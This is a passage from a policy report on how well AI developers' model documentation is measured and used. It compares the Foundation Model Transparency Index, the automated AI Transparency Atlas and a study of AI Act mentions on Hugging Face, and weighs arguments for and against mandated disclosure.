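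Comparisons within one edition are safer, because every company faced the same questions. In 2025, companies that had signed at least part of the Code of Practice scored 11.2 points higher on average than the others. The Code is very unlikely to have caused this difference, because it was published in July 2025, after the companies had prepared their reports. More open companies may have been more willing to sign. (Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, was also one of the Code's authors.) An edition covering late 2026 would be the first to measure disclosure under the threat of fines.

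### The AI Transparency Atlas

The Index is slow and expensive to produce, and the 2025 edition took its researchers about a year. By contrast, the AI Transparency Atlas, a project by Mamirov and colleagues, used automation to grade 50 models' public documentation for under $3. For each item on its list, software searches the web for relevant documents. Three language models then classify the item as covered in detail, merely mentioned or left out, and the majority decides. Safety evaluations make up 25% of the score, critical risks such as cyberattacks 20% and training data 15%.

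The two projects scored some companies very differently, and a company could truthfully quote either score as its "transparency". xAI scored about 80% in the Atlas and 14 out of 100 in the Index. The Atlas covered a newer version of xAI's model, but the gap is probably due mainly to what each project measures. Safety testing and critical risks make up 45% of the Atlas score, while about a third of the Index concerns the resources used to build the model, about which xAI disclosed almost nothing.

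Mamirov and colleagues do not report comparing their software's grades with those of human experts. Wan and colleagues made a related comparison for the six companies that submitted no report, using an AI agent to search for information alongside the human researchers. On average per company, the agent found information that people had missed on 13 indicators and missed information that people had found on 8. It was good at finding facts scattered over many web pages and worse at reading a few long documents closely. It also returned material that looked relevant but was not, and often only an expert could tell. Automated searches are therefore a good way to find documents, but people need to check automated grades before anyone uses them against a company.

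Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that providers could tailor their disclosures to score well, but argue that this is harder when the grading requires specific details. A developer could still invent those details, and the grading software could not detect this.

### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

Both projects concentrate on well-known developers. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) looked at everyone who shares models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face. They searched about 4.2 million documentation cards, a million discussions and 73 million commits (records of changes) for the name or number of the Act. Two people then read all the matches. More than half were false matches, many of them because the abbreviation "AIA" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

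| Type of record | Records that mention the AI Act | Most common kind of mention |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 1,394 | Statements about compliance or responsibility (1,129) |
| Discussions | 41 | Statements about compliance or responsibility (16) |
| Commits | 132 | Changes to such statements (63) |

The cards that mention the Act make up 0.033% of the total. This figure doesn't measure compliance, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not cover most uploads, and a developer can document a model properly without naming the law. Most mentions are a sentence or a paragraph long, and they tend to state who is responsible for complying, often the user, without explaining how anyone has complied. One owner argued that a model fell outside the rules because the Act sets a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, but that number comes from the Commission's guidelines.

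The discussions also show that the public can't be expected to do much to police these documents. Fifteen of the 41 discussions alleged a violation, but one person started ten of those, leaving only five from anyone else. Other users reported that person for spam in three cases. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend that Hugging Face automatically check whether a model needs documentation and provide templates. A template would help the owner who misread the threshold, but it could also make empty statements easier to produce.

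### What each check can establish

None of these checks covers all three properties. The table includes the graded training summaries from an earlier section and Smith and colleagues' survey of 400 people.

| Check | Complete? | True? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request under Article 91 | Yes | Partly, because a false answer risks a fine | No |
| Evaluation under Article 92 | No | Yes, for results that a tester can reproduce | No |
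| Whistleblower's report | Sometimes | Yes, if the insider knows the facts | No |
| Transparency Index | Yes, against its own 100 indicators | No | Only through the choice of indicators |
| AI Transparency Atlas | Yes, against its own list | No | Only through the choice of weights |
| Hugging Face study | No, it counts mentions | No | No |
| Grades for training summaries | Yes | Only for obvious errors | Partly, in the graders' judgement |
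| Survey of users, builders and policymakers | No | No | Partly, in readers' own opinion |

Completeness gets most of the attention because anyone can check it by comparing the document with a list. Checking whether a disclosure is true requires access or a test. The evidence is weakest in the "useful" column, since none of the work in the table measured whether better documentation led readers to choose better models or build safer products.

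### The case against mandated disclosure

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that lawmakers constantly require companies to disclose information, in loan agreements, medical consent forms and privacy policies for example, and that these requirements almost always fail. A disclosure works only if lawmakers ask for the right information, the company supplies it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it well.

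If a process needs all five of its steps to succeed, and each independently succeeds 80% of the time, the whole process succeeds only 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 50% per step, it succeeds 3% of the time.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also point out that disclosures accumulate, so a person might manage to read one privacy policy but not the hundreds that apply to them. They think lawmakers like disclosure because it looks like action and costs the government little, so it can replace rules that would do more good.

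Most of their examples concern ordinary people facing an unfamiliar decision, and the argument is strong for such people, including the job applicant. In Smith and colleagues' survey, only 29% of ordinary users knew of system cards or had used them. Few applicants would read the documentation of a model inside a tool they may not know exists, and fewer could act on it.

### When disclosure works

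Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil were more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of American disclosure policies. They found that disclosure can work if it becomes part of what people already do. Readers must get the information when they are making a decision, in a form they can use, and must have a reason and the ability to act on it. The company must then notice that they are acting differently, and have a reason and the ability to improve.

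Their best-known example is restaurant hygiene. From 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County had to display their latest inspection grade in the window. Diners understand an A or a C immediately and can eat elsewhere, and owners who lose customers know how to fix the problem. An early study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. However, when Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the case with better data in 2019, the effect disappeared. A large salmonella outbreak in southern California had already begun to fade before the grades were introduced, and neighbouring counties without grades showed a similar improvement. The benefit is doubtful even for a simple letter grade, so it can't be assumed for a twenty-page model document.

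### Builders and regulators as readers

Model documentation is mostly for experts, which weakens some of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections. The software company has to choose a model anyway, knows what it wants to ask, and may lose customers or break the law if it chooses badly. In the survey, 73% of builders knew of system cards or had used them, and this group rated their usefulness at 80 out of 100, compared with 69 among ordinary users who knew of them. Respondents also picked the three most useful kinds of disclosure in different situations. When the task changed from an everyday question to choosing a model for a product, the share of builders who picked at least one item such as audits, benchmarks or training data rose from 56% to 77%. These are survey answers, though, and people may behave differently under a deadline.

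Fung, Graham and Weil's conditions for readers are only partly met. The company can understand a result and has a reason to act on it. But the documents may arrive too late for a first comparison, and the company's expertise doesn't help with results the documents omit.

Disclosure seems to have a weaker effect on the developer. If the software company rejects a model because of its Polish score, the developer may not learn why, and Polish CVs may be too small a market to justify more training. With so few suppliers, the company may also have to accept a model with known faults. Disclosure can still improve the company's product, even if the model doesn't change, because the company can test more carefully or keep a recruiter involved.

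The Index offers some indirect evidence that business customers influence disclosure. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want assurances about data and risks because they take on those risks. But the sample is tiny, and Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39. Another company declined to take part, saying that this kind of transparency is not appropriate for companies that serve businesses.

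Unlike diners and builders, regulators can order a developer to change something, so they don't need to wait for the market to react. Reading documents is their job, but they can still be given too much to read. A 36-person unit with more than 30 sets of replies may read the most alarming ones closely and skim the rest, and a developer could hide a bad result deep in a long document. Regulators should ask for a short list of the worst known results, with the full records available on demand.

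Ben-Shahar and Schneider's worry that disclosure replaces stronger rules is partly justified here too. The Act also sets requirements for high-risk products, but the EU postponed them for recruitment tools. Until December 2027, it will therefore rely more on documentation for these tools than lawmakers had planned.

### Evidence that companies change what they do

So far, the clearest measured changes are in what companies publish. By late 2025, 8 of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the Index with prompting some of these disclosures. An earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration such protection had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. A published security policy gives outsiders a claim they can test, though it doesn't show that the company's security is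 good.

A few signs suggest that companies have changed more than what they publish. Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework, in line with the Code, though it might have done so anyway. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, announced on Hugging Face that they had retired both models, partly to prepare for the Act. Retiring an old model avoids paperwork without disclosing anything more about it. Neither example shows that anyone suffered less harm.

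Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment in which they ask 200 small software companies to each build a simple CV tool on the same model. Half would receive the standard form, and the other half would also receive a capability statement with results by language. If 40 companies in the first group and 60 in the second tested their tools on Polish CVs, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so the statement would very probably have changed what the companies did. The researchers should then run every finished tool on the same Polish CVs, because a company might read the warning, run a test and still sell the tool unchanged.
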